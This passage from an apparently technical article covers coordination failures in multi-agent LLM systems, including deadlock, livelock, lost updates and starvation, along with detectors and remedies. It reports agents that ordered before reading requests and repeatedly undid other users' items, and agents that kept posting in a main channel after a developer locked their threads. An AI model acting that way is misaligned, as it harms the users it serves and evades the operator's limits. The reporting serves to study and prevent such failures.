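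Most of the clinic's other failures were not stalls. Sonnet 5's agents often ended the call after offering a waitlist place or self-care advice, and Opus 5's agents often booked the patient on a later day. These outcomes would all satisfy a requirement that every call eventually end. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book a same-day visit before ending the call, to accept no alternative, and to act on information from relatives. The teams' success rate rose to 95% with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, above both coordinators' rates.

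### Orders placed before the messages were read

In the group-order environment, between 4 and 16 agents filled one food cart or trip booking. One user in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In episodes that ended in an order, someone had sent this request to the ordering agent 94–99% of the time, depending on the model, but it was in that agent's context (the text it can see) only 47–67% of the time. Orders honoured the request in 56–68% of cases when the agent could see it and 19–36% when it could not.

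The order goes through too early, which is a safety violation rather than a stall. TraceFix's check for leftover messages would probably miss it, because the agent can read its messages after ordering and leave the channel empty at the end. The model needs an invariant that no agent places an order while it has unread messages.

Paliskara and colleagues enforced this rule in software and reran episodes that had failed. The figures are the shares of reruns that honoured the request:

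| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The software refuses an order while the agent has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, with notes on each person's items and sign-off by every agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The first row is the baseline, because many failed episodes succeed on a second attempt without any change. The unread-message rule improved on that baseline by 28 to 32 percentage points, while choosing a lead added almost nothing.

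These rules can themselves cause stalls. An agent that goes back to read its messages may find new ones when it tries to order again. The strictest version also cancels an agent's sign-off whenever that person's items change. One agent that has stopped, or two that keep reversing each other's edits, can then block the order indefinitely. The recovery rates cover only reruns that ended in an order, so they don't measure how often the rules left a group without one.

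Agents edited against each other's requests. In 72.5% of Opus 5 episodes and 74.0% of Sonnet 5 episodes, an agent made at least one change that worsened the order of the user with the special request, such as removing an item they had asked for. One Sonnet 5 episode contained 519 such changes. Many of them must have been reversed, since an agent can hardly worsen the same small order 519 times unless someone keeps restoring it. Limiting edits per item would stop such a loop, and counting reversals in the log would reveal it.

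Written rules helped less reliably. Among other things, they told agents to wait until everyone had something in the cart and not to touch other people's items without permission. The share of orders that honoured the request rose from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5, but 73% of Opus 5 episodes still contained a harmful edit.

With Opus 5, the share of episodes that ended without any order fell from 12.9% to 3.5%, although one might expect a rule to wait for everyone to increase it. The food-order rules also assigned checkout to whoever opened the cart, which may have ended some standoffs.

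### Repeated steps and endless conversations

Researchers had already recorded stalls of this kind in earlier agent systems. Cemri, Pan and their colleagues (2025) published MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, based on more than 1,600 records of runs from seven agent frameworks, with models such as GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that the most common failure was repeating a step, at 15.7%, and the third most common was failing to recognise when to stop, at 12.4%.

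Those models are several generations old, so the percentages are not a guide to current systems. The two categories also don't correspond exactly to livelock. An agent that repeats a step may be retrying something that will eventually work, and one that continues after the task is complete only wastes tokens. A termination check would find a protocol that lets either behavior continue forever, and a limit on rounds would stop both.

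Repetition alone is a poor sign of failure in newer models too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. A monitor that stopped every agent after a repeated step would have interrupted a larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that MAST's repeated-step category assumes a shared process and does not arise when each agent keeps its own context. But agents with separate contexts can still repeat themselves as a group. The paper's taxonomy includes "filing with a request outstanding", which closely resembles ordering with unread messages.

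A developer's blog post, *It turns out the hardest part of live multi-agent dev teams* (2026), describes agents that shared a chat channel. They read every message, considered whether it was meant for them, and posted their reasoning. Each post was another message for the other agents to consider, and within minutes the channel was full of agents discussing whether to talk. The agents recognised the problem and asked for help. When the developer locked their threads, they continued in the main channel or opened new threads.

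A simple model shows how easily this starts. Suppose each of $N$ agents replies to any message from another agent with probability $p$, independently of the rest. One message then produces on average

$$R = p\,(N-1)$$

replies. If $R$ is below 1, the conversation dies out after an average of $1/(1-R)$ messages, counting the first. With seven agents and a 10% chance of a reply, that is 2.5 messages. With a 20% chance, $R$ is 1.2 and the conversation may never end. Adding agents raises $R$ even if each one is as restrained as before.

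This conversation is a livelock. It passes a topology check if everyone may post in the channel, and it has no stuck state. It also passes the option-to-complete check, because any agent could stay silent. TraceFix's model checker might still catch it by accident, because it treats the limit on queued messages as an invariant and would report an execution in which agents post faster than others read.

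The developer told the agents to reply only when addressed by name and had an orchestrating agent enforce the rule. That made things much worse, perhaps because each reprimand was another message to discuss. Ordinary code can enforce the rule without adding messages, by delivering each message only to the agent named in it. Each message then has one possible reply instead of $N-1$. Two agents that always answer each other can still continue forever, so the conversation also needs a limit.

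### Updates that disappear without an error

Anthropic's project to build a C compiler used parallel agents, with none in charge. Each agent locked a task, did the work, merged the others' changes, pushed its own and removed the lock. An agent that holds only one lock at a time can't take part in a circular wait over locks. But locking a task doesn't lock the files it changes, so agents working on different tasks can edit the same file. Merge conflicts were frequent, though the agents could resolve them.

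Version control reports when two edits overlap, but many agent frameworks also keep shared state in a store that simply accepts the latest write. Suppose two developer agents both read a list of ten open tasks, and each adds a new task and saves a list of eleven. The second save replaces the first, so one new task is lost. This failure is called a *lost update*. Both agents finish, every message arrives, and no log contains an error.

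Khan reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own regression test for an open issue. TLC can find this fault in a model if reading and saving have separate labels and an invariant requires every saved addition to remain in the list. The usual remedy is to attach a version number to the list and check it before saving:

```
r1: seen := version;  draft := tasks;
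w1: if (version = seen) {
      tasks := draft \o <<"new task">>;  version := version + 1;
    } else { goto r1; };
```

The `\o` operator joins two lists. The check and the save share one label, so a real store has to do both in a single call.

This loop resembles the livelock of the two writers who back off, except that an agent has to retry only if another agent has saved since it last read the list. Each retry therefore means that some agent made progress. A slow agent can still lose to faster ones every time and starve.

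The version check above protects one item that an agent both reads and writes. Stale generation, as in the flight booking with the outdated trip date, is harder to prevent, because the agent reads one item and acts on another. Khan's definition compares times. Operation $i$ reads an item $c$ at time $r_i$ and saves its result at time $w_i$, while another agent's operation $j$ saves a new value of $c$ at time $w_j$. The anomaly occurs if

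$$r_i < w_j < w_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{the value } i \text{ read} \neq \text{the value } j \text{ saved}.$$

A program can test this on a finished log if the log records reads as well as writes, but many logs record only writes.

### Effects that happen in the wrong order

An agent's actions can also take effect in the wrong order, even when it reads current data and requests the right actions. For example, a developer agent might request a database migration and then a deployment in the same turn. If the framework starts both calls at once and the deployment finishes first, the new code runs against the old database. Khan calls this *tool-effect reordering* and demonstrated it in LangGraph's ToolNode, the component that runs the tool calls a model requests.

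A model checker misses the fault if the model treats both calls as one step. A runtime monitor that tracks each agent's place in the protocol could also approve it, because the agent requested the calls in the right order. The monitor would need to wait for the first call to finish before releasing the second. Khan's sequencer removed the reordering by making effects occur in the order the agent requested them, though this presumably loses some of the time that parallel calls save. An email or payment sent out of order may be impossible to correct afterward.

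### What prevention costs

Khan measured the cost of preventing stale generation with two methods. Under locking, an agent claims the data before reading it. Under *snapshot isolation*, agents work without locks, and the runtime rejects a write if anything the agent read has changed in the meantime. In one test, three agents in turn reported, prioritised and resolved a support ticket, using gpt-4o:

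| | No protection | Locking | Snapshot isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with stale generation | 33% | 0% | 3% |
| Cost per 1,000 sessions | $3.23 | $5.21 | $3.13 |

The small saving with snapshot isolation is within the noise. In a more sensitive comparison on another task, snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens. Locking added the most tokens on the ticket task, where it also doubled the running time with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

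The 3% remained because this version of snapshot isolation checked only operations that wrote something. In those sessions, the second agent read an early version of the ticket and passed on its decision without saving anything, so the runtime never checked whether the ticket had changed. A stricter version also checks operations that only read.

The cost of snapshot isolation depends on how often agents collide. In a separate test with 2 to 16 agents competing for the same data, token use rose in proportion to the share of writes that the runtime rejected:

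$$\text{extra tokens} \approx 108\% \times \text{rejection rate}.$$

Each rejection therefore adds about one repeated model call. A workflow would use about 11% more tokens if the runtime rejected one write in ten, and about 54% more if it rejected half.

The prices for the ticket task leave out work that never got done. In Khan's main tests, the runtime dropped a conflicting operation instead of retrying it. In one task, an editor and a reviewer worked on the same document, and without protection every session produced a stale generation. Both methods eliminated these, but the runtime discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session, which a check for stale data would not detect.

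## Detecting and breaking a stall in operation

A workflow can stall even after passing a model check if an agent skips a step, the harness switches an agent off, or the checked model left out a retry. An operator then has to recognise the stall while the agents are running. The operator can detect deadlock from the record of which agents are waiting for which, livelock from activity that finishes nothing, and starvation from how long each agent has been waiting.

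### The wait-for graph

In a *wait-for graph*, each node is an agent, and an arrow from one agent to another means that the first can't continue until the second releases something or replies. Suppose a documentation agent and a research agent work alongside the developer and the CI agent. The lock manager's records might give these arrows:

```
developer      -> CI agent     (wants the build server)
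CI agent       -> developer    (wants the repository)
documentation  -> developer    (wants the repository)
```

The first two arrows form a cycle. Each agent in it needs a lock that only the other can release, so this is a deadlock. The research agent may be silent, but it has no outgoing arrow because it is working.

The documentation agent is stuck too, although it isn't part of the cycle. Knapp (1987), in *Deadlock Detection in Distributed Databases*, points out that an algorithm looking for cycles may never report such an agent. Following the arrows backwards from the cycle finds every affected agent.

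Out-of-date records can make the monitor detect a *phantom deadlock*, a cycle of waits that never existed. This happens if the developer releases the repository and then requests the build server, but the monitor learns of the request first. A real deadlock doesn't go away by itself, so the monitor can read all the records again before acting. If every request and lock grant in the cycle is the same one as before, all those waits existed together between the two readings, and the deadlock is real.

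*SyncPlan* (2026) applies the method to LLM agents that follow a coordinator's plan. Its runtime checks the wait-for graph for cycles on every frame. If it finds one, the coordinator makes a new plan.

### When any one reply is enough

A cycle proves deadlock only if each agent in it needs everything it is waiting for, but agents often wait for several possible messages and continue when any one arrives. Suppose a reviewer is waiting for a request from developer A or developer B. Developer A is waiting for a verdict that the reviewer never sent, and developer B is still editing. The reviewer and A form a cycle, but B's next request will wake the reviewer, so there is no deadlock yet.

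If B also ends up waiting for a forgotten verdict, nobody is left to wake any of them. The three agents now form a *knot*, a set of waiting agents with no path out to an active one. Writing $\to^*$ for a path of any number of arrows, a waiting agent $i$ is in a knot if

$$\forall j : \; i \to^* j \;\Rightarrow\; j \to^* i .$$

*Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Chandy, Misra and Haas, 1983) defines this kind of deadlock as a set of idle agents, each waiting only for others in the set, with no messages in transit between them. The last condition matters for queues because a reviewer with an unread request can still proceed. *Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection* (2025) similarly treats a service as locked only if the response it needs isn't already in its input queue.

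A plain search for knots can miss a stall when an agent has exited. If developer B exits instead of waiting, it has no outgoing arrow, just like a working agent, so the search would treat B as a way out. Chandy and colleagues count a terminated process as idle and waiting for nobody, so the three agents still meet their conditions. The exited data analyst in TraceFix's survey-paper workflow is an example.

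Some agents need a mixture, such as the repository lock and a reply from either of two reviewers. Knapp knew of no familiar graph pattern that describes deadlock for such requests. But a central monitor can handle every case with a short procedure:

1. Mark every agent that is working or has an unread message that lets it continue.
2. Mark each waiting agent whose needs the marked agents could meet. An agent that needs every item qualifies only if all the agents it is waiting for are marked, while one that can use any reply needs just one.
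3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes. The unfinished agents that remain unmarked are deadlocked.

In the lock example, this marks only the research agent and correctly leaves the documentation agent among the stuck ones.

### Detection without a central record

If one lock manager and one message broker handle every wait, they already have the information the procedure needs. Agents on separate servers may have no such central record. For locks, Chandy and colleagues have the local lock software send short messages called *probes* along the arrows:

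1. When an agent starts waiting, the software sends a probe with that agent's name to whoever holds the lock.
2. If the holder is working, its software discards the probe.
3. If the holder is also waiting, its software forwards the probe to the next holder, but only the first time it receives one with that name.
4. If the probe comes back to the agent that started it, there is a deadlock.

Suppose the CI agent requests the repository while the developer is still editing. The CI agent's probe stops at the developer. When the developer later requests the build server, its probe travels to the CI agent and back. The cycle forms only when the last agent starts waiting, so a check should run each time any agent starts to wait.

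If a message from any one of several agents is enough to wake a waiting agent, the algorithm uses queries and replies. An agent that starts waiting queries every agent that could wake it. Each recipient that is also waiting queries the agents that could wake it, and replies only if it is still waiting, without interruption, when all of them have replied. A repeat of the same query gets an immediate reply, which stops the messages from circling. The first agent is deadlocked if all its queries get replies. In the example with two developers, B discards the reviewer's query because it is editing, so the reviewer never gets both replies and doesn't report a deadlock.

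Agents that have exited or crashed have to reply as well, so some other component must notice the exit and reply for them.

A deadlock search needs at most one probe in each direction between each pair of agents that communicate, or 90 probes for ten fully connected agents. Chandy and colleagues suggest starting a search only after an agent has been idle for a time $T$, which saves messages when most waits are short. Agents that work for minutes between requests send few probes, so $T$ can be a few seconds.

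Designing a distributed detector is riskier than running one. Knapp lists several published algorithms that their inventors had "proved" correct but that missed real deadlocks or reported false ones. For ten agents on one machine, a central record is safer.

### Waits that leave no arrow

A wait-for graph built from lock requests contains only the waits that software records. If a lock tool returns "busy", no request stays pending, and the agent looks active between attempts. An agent can also decide to wait without requesting anything, and if every agent does this, a cycle detector would find nothing. Hasan and BusiReddyGari report that in DPBench the agents' actions showed waiting as a default choice more than the classic circular wait.

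An agent may also be waiting for one that is stuck in a loop, such as a developer waiting for a looping reviewer. The reviewer counts as active, and Chandy and colleagues treat a process waiting for an active one as not deadlocked. They note that no program can decide in general whether such a loop will end, because that would mean solving the halting problem. A monitor for livelock therefore has to rely on limits and signs of progress.

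### Limits on steps and tokens

The simplest protection against endless activity is a cap on the number of steps. For the JavaScript version of its LangGraph framework, LangChain documents a default of 25 *super-steps* per run, each of which can include several nodes running in parallel. A run that exceeds the limit ends with an error. According to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* page, the error often comes from an infinite loop, such as two nodes that keep handing over to each other, but complex graphs can also reach the default limit naturally.

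The unit is easy to misread. nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a question on LangChain's forum, described a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that stayed within a limit of 50. Another user explained from the source code that a whole round of parallel tool calls counts as one super-step, which puts that run at about 33 to 35. If the limit is $L$, $h$ extra hooks run around each model call and $s$ hooks run once per run, the number of model calls is at most

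$$N \le \frac{L - s}{h + 2} .$$

With a limit of 25 and no hooks, an agent can make 12 model calls. Adding one monitoring hook before each call and one after cuts this to six.

General workflow engines allow far more steps. Cloudflare's *Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance* (2026) announced a default limit of 10,000 steps for paying customers, up from a fixed 1,024. If each step were a 30-second model call, a loop could run for almost three and a half days before reaching the default limit.

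A cap on each agent can miss a loop that runs through several of them. Suppose a program calls a writer and a reviewer in turn, each as a separate run with a limit of 25 super-steps. A revision takes eight super-steps and a review takes four. Each call starts counting from zero, so neither agent reaches its limit, even though the pair has used 600 super-steps after 50 rounds. If both agents are nodes in one graph, they share a limit and each round uses at least two super-steps. The default limit of 25 then ends the loop after about 12 rounds, even if the revision is making progress and needs 13.

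A token budget for the whole workflow catches the loop wherever it runs and directly limits the bill, but the looping pair can use up tokens that other agents need to finish. Neither a token budget nor a step cap detects agents blocked inside lock calls, since they take no steps and use no tokens. Detecting them requires a time limit or a wait-for graph.

A cap guarantees that the run ends, even if the task is unfinished. LangGraph raises an error when the run reaches its cap. The forum reply also describes limits on model calls or time that end the run normally and keep the partial result. With such a time limit, the run looks complete to whatever uses the result. In the review loop, an unapproved draft would then look finished, so the result needs its own status, such as "stopped at limit". The same reply shows how to resume a stopped run from its last saved state with a limit of 200. That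 helps a long task, but a livelock would just continue for another 200 super-steps.

### Telling repetition from revision

A *repeated-action detector* raises an alarm when an agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments several times. It catches an agent that keeps trying to open a missing file, but misses a stalled writer agent whose drafts keep changing, because the arguments differ each time. A detector that compares only consecutive actions also misses an agent that alternates between two calls.

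Another approach is to compare a short fingerprint, or *hash*, of the shared state over time. The two writers who back off return to exactly the same locks and files in each round, so the hash would repeat. Several repeats justify an alarm, although they don't prove that the loop will continue, because a language model may choose differently next time.

Livelock is harder to detect in text. Suppose the reviewer asks for a source for one claim, and the writer keeps rewording the paragraph without adding one. Every draft has a new hash, so comparing hashes doesn't reveal the loop. Measuring similarity can also fail. If the monitor raises an alarm when consecutive drafts are more than 99% alike, it will interrupt a writer who is usefully correcting one wrong figure per round in a 5,000-word paper, since each correction changes far less than 1% of the text. Rewording a 100-word paragraph in the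 same paper may change nearly 2%, in which case the alarm would miss the livelock.

A better signal is the work still to be done. The monitor can count the reviewer's unresolved comments and raise an alarm if the count hasn't reached a new low in three rounds. These are the results for the two writers, assuming that each correction closes one comment and the second writer needs eight rounds:

| Monitor | Rewords for ever | Corrects one figure per round |
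|---|---|---|
| 25 steps per agent call | no alarm | no alarm |
| Same action repeated | no alarm | no alarm |
| Same state repeated | no alarm | no alarm |
| Drafts over 99% alike | no alarm | false alarm |
| No new low in open comments for three rounds | alarm | no alarm |
| Ten rounds per draft | alarm | no alarm |

The comment count can also mislead, because a reviewer may discover a serious new problem in round six, and a writer may close comments without dealing with them. The check works best if the reviewer closes the comments, or if a program can measure progress directly, for example by counting failing tests.

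### Measuring who gets passed over

For starvation, the monitor should record two things for each agent: its longest wait, and how often another agent that asked later got the resource first. If request $r$ arrived at time $a_r$ and the agent received the resource at time $g_r$, the longest wait up to the present time $t$ is

$$W = \max_r \big(\min(g_r, t) - a_r\big),$$

with $g_r = \infty$ for a request that is still pending.

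This measure must include pending requests. Suppose developers A and B pass the repository lock back and forth, holding it for two minutes each, while developer C has been waiting since 10:04. At 11:00, the average wait for completed requests is about two minutes. That average excludes C's request, which has been pending for 56 minutes while A and B have taken the lock 28 times.

The two measures distinguish between causes of a long wait. If C had waited 56 minutes while A kept the lock the whole time, C would not have been passed over, and the problem would be that A was slow or dead. If the lock tool returns "busy", the monitor has to count C's retries as one wait, or it will record many short refusals.

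A first-come, first-served queue also supplies a natural alarm level. If $n$ agents each have at most one request in the queue and hold the lock for at most $H$ minutes, no wait should exceed

$$(n-1)H .$$

For the three developers, that is four minutes. A longer wait means that an agent held the lock too long or the queue isn't working. Agents that have stopped asking for anything need a different measure, such as the time since each last completed some work.

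### How a timeout turns a deadlock into a livelock

The usual first remedy for a deadlock is a timeout. Suppose the developer and the CI agent each work for two minutes between their first and second locks. Each waits one minute for the second lock, then releases everything and starts again:

| Minute | Developer | CI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes the repository | takes the build server |
| 2 | asks for the build server | asks for the repository |
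| 3 | times out, releases, takes the repository again | times out, releases, takes the build server again |
| 5 | asks for the build server | asks for the repository |
| 6 | times out, releases, takes the repository again | times out, releases, takes the build server again |

The deadlock has become a livelock. The wait-for graph has a cycle only during the last minute of each round, and a monitor that waits more than a minute before searching for a cycle will never start searching. The monitor's waiting time $T$ has to be shorter than the timeout.

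Timeouts also interrupt agents that are not deadlocked. If a build takes 12 minutes and the limit is 10, a retry discards good work and may fail the same way. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* lets designers set timeouts and retry policies for individual graph nodes, so a slow build can have a longer limit than a quick search. If a node sent a message before it timed out, a retry may send the message again.

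To avoid the symmetric retry, the monitor picks one agent as the *victim* and makes it release its locks while the other continues. If the monitor always picks the same agent, that agent starves. One solution is to choose the agent that started most recently and let it keep its original start time when it restarts, so that it eventually becomes the oldest in any conflict and gets its turn.

In the mobile-robot systems described in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), resolving one deadlock can cause another that leads back to the first, which the thesis calls a "resolution loop". A coordinator that responds to each deadlock with a new plan, as in *SyncPlan*, could have the same problem if its plans keep recreating the same waits. Counting recoveries per task would reveal such a loop.

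*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a runtime that prevents deadlock by ruling out cycles of waiting agents. When one agent sends another a request, the sender sleeps and the recipient wakes up. If the recipient was itself waiting for replies, the runtime cancels those waits, so no chain of waiting can lead back to the sender. These rules would still allow livelock, because two agents could keep sending each other requests forever, with each request cancelling the recipient's wait.

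### Taking a lock away

Forced release breaks a deadlock without the agent's cooperation, and it also recovers locks from agents that have crashed. The lock manager can grant each lock for a limited time, say 10 minutes, and release it unless the agent renews it. However, an agent that takes 11 minutes to respond without renewing its lock will still act as if it holds the lock, and may overwrite the next holder's work.

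A numbered lock prevents an agent that has lost its lock from overwriting the next agent's work. The lock manager gives each new grant a higher number, and the repository rejects any write with a number lower than the highest it has received. The runtime should also tell the first agent that it has lost the lock, because its context would not otherwise show this. Any half-finished edits need to be undone before the next agent starts.

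### Back-off, queues and ageing

*Random back-off* gives the retrying agents different delays, so that one can take both locks before the other returns. The delays have to be long compared with the time between the first lock and the second. If that time is $d$ and each agent draws a delay between zero and $D$, with $D \ge d$, the chance that they block each other again is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)^2 .$$

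If two ordinary programs take one millisecond between locks and retry after random delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the chance that they collide again is about 2%. For agents that work for two minutes between locks, delays of up to ten minutes still leave a 36% chance, and delays of up to two minutes never help. Ordinary code should pick the delay, because copies of one model asked for a random number may well give the same answer. If the range of delays grows after each failure, an agent that has failed many times tends to lose to newcomers.

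A first-come, first-served queue can prevent starvation but not a circular wait. One agent with a two-hour job delays every agent behind it. An agent whose request times out loses its place in the queue, so short timeouts can cause starvation again.

*Priority ageing* lets urgent work go first without making other work wait for ever. The scheduler starts each request at a base priority $b$ and raises it by $r$ points per minute. A request with base $b_{\text{low}}$ can then lose only to requests with base $b_{\text{high}}$ that arrive within the next

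$$\frac{b_{\text{high}} - b_{\text{low}}}{r}$$

minutes. With a difference of ten points and a rise of half a point per minute, that is 20 minutes. HeraSys leaves a term of this kind as an option. If the priority rises too quickly, the scheduler behaves like a plain queue and urgent work loses its advantage. If it rises too slowly, the bound exists but is hours long.

### Escalation to a person

Some stalls can't be resolved by retrying and need a person to make a decision. If a reviewer demands a source that the writer can't access, the writer will fail in every round, but a person can provide the source, drop the claim or overrule the reviewer. The message to that person should include the information needed to decide. For a deadlock, this is the cycle, the locks involved and any unfinished edits. For a review loop, it is the latest draft and the open comments.

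If agents escalate ten tasks an hour to a person who resolves six, the backlog grows by four an hour, and waiting for that person becomes the longest wait in the workflow. Escalated requests therefore need the same waiting-time measures as locks, and a default action if nobody answers in time. For the unapproved draft, the system could close the task as unfinished and release everything the task holds.
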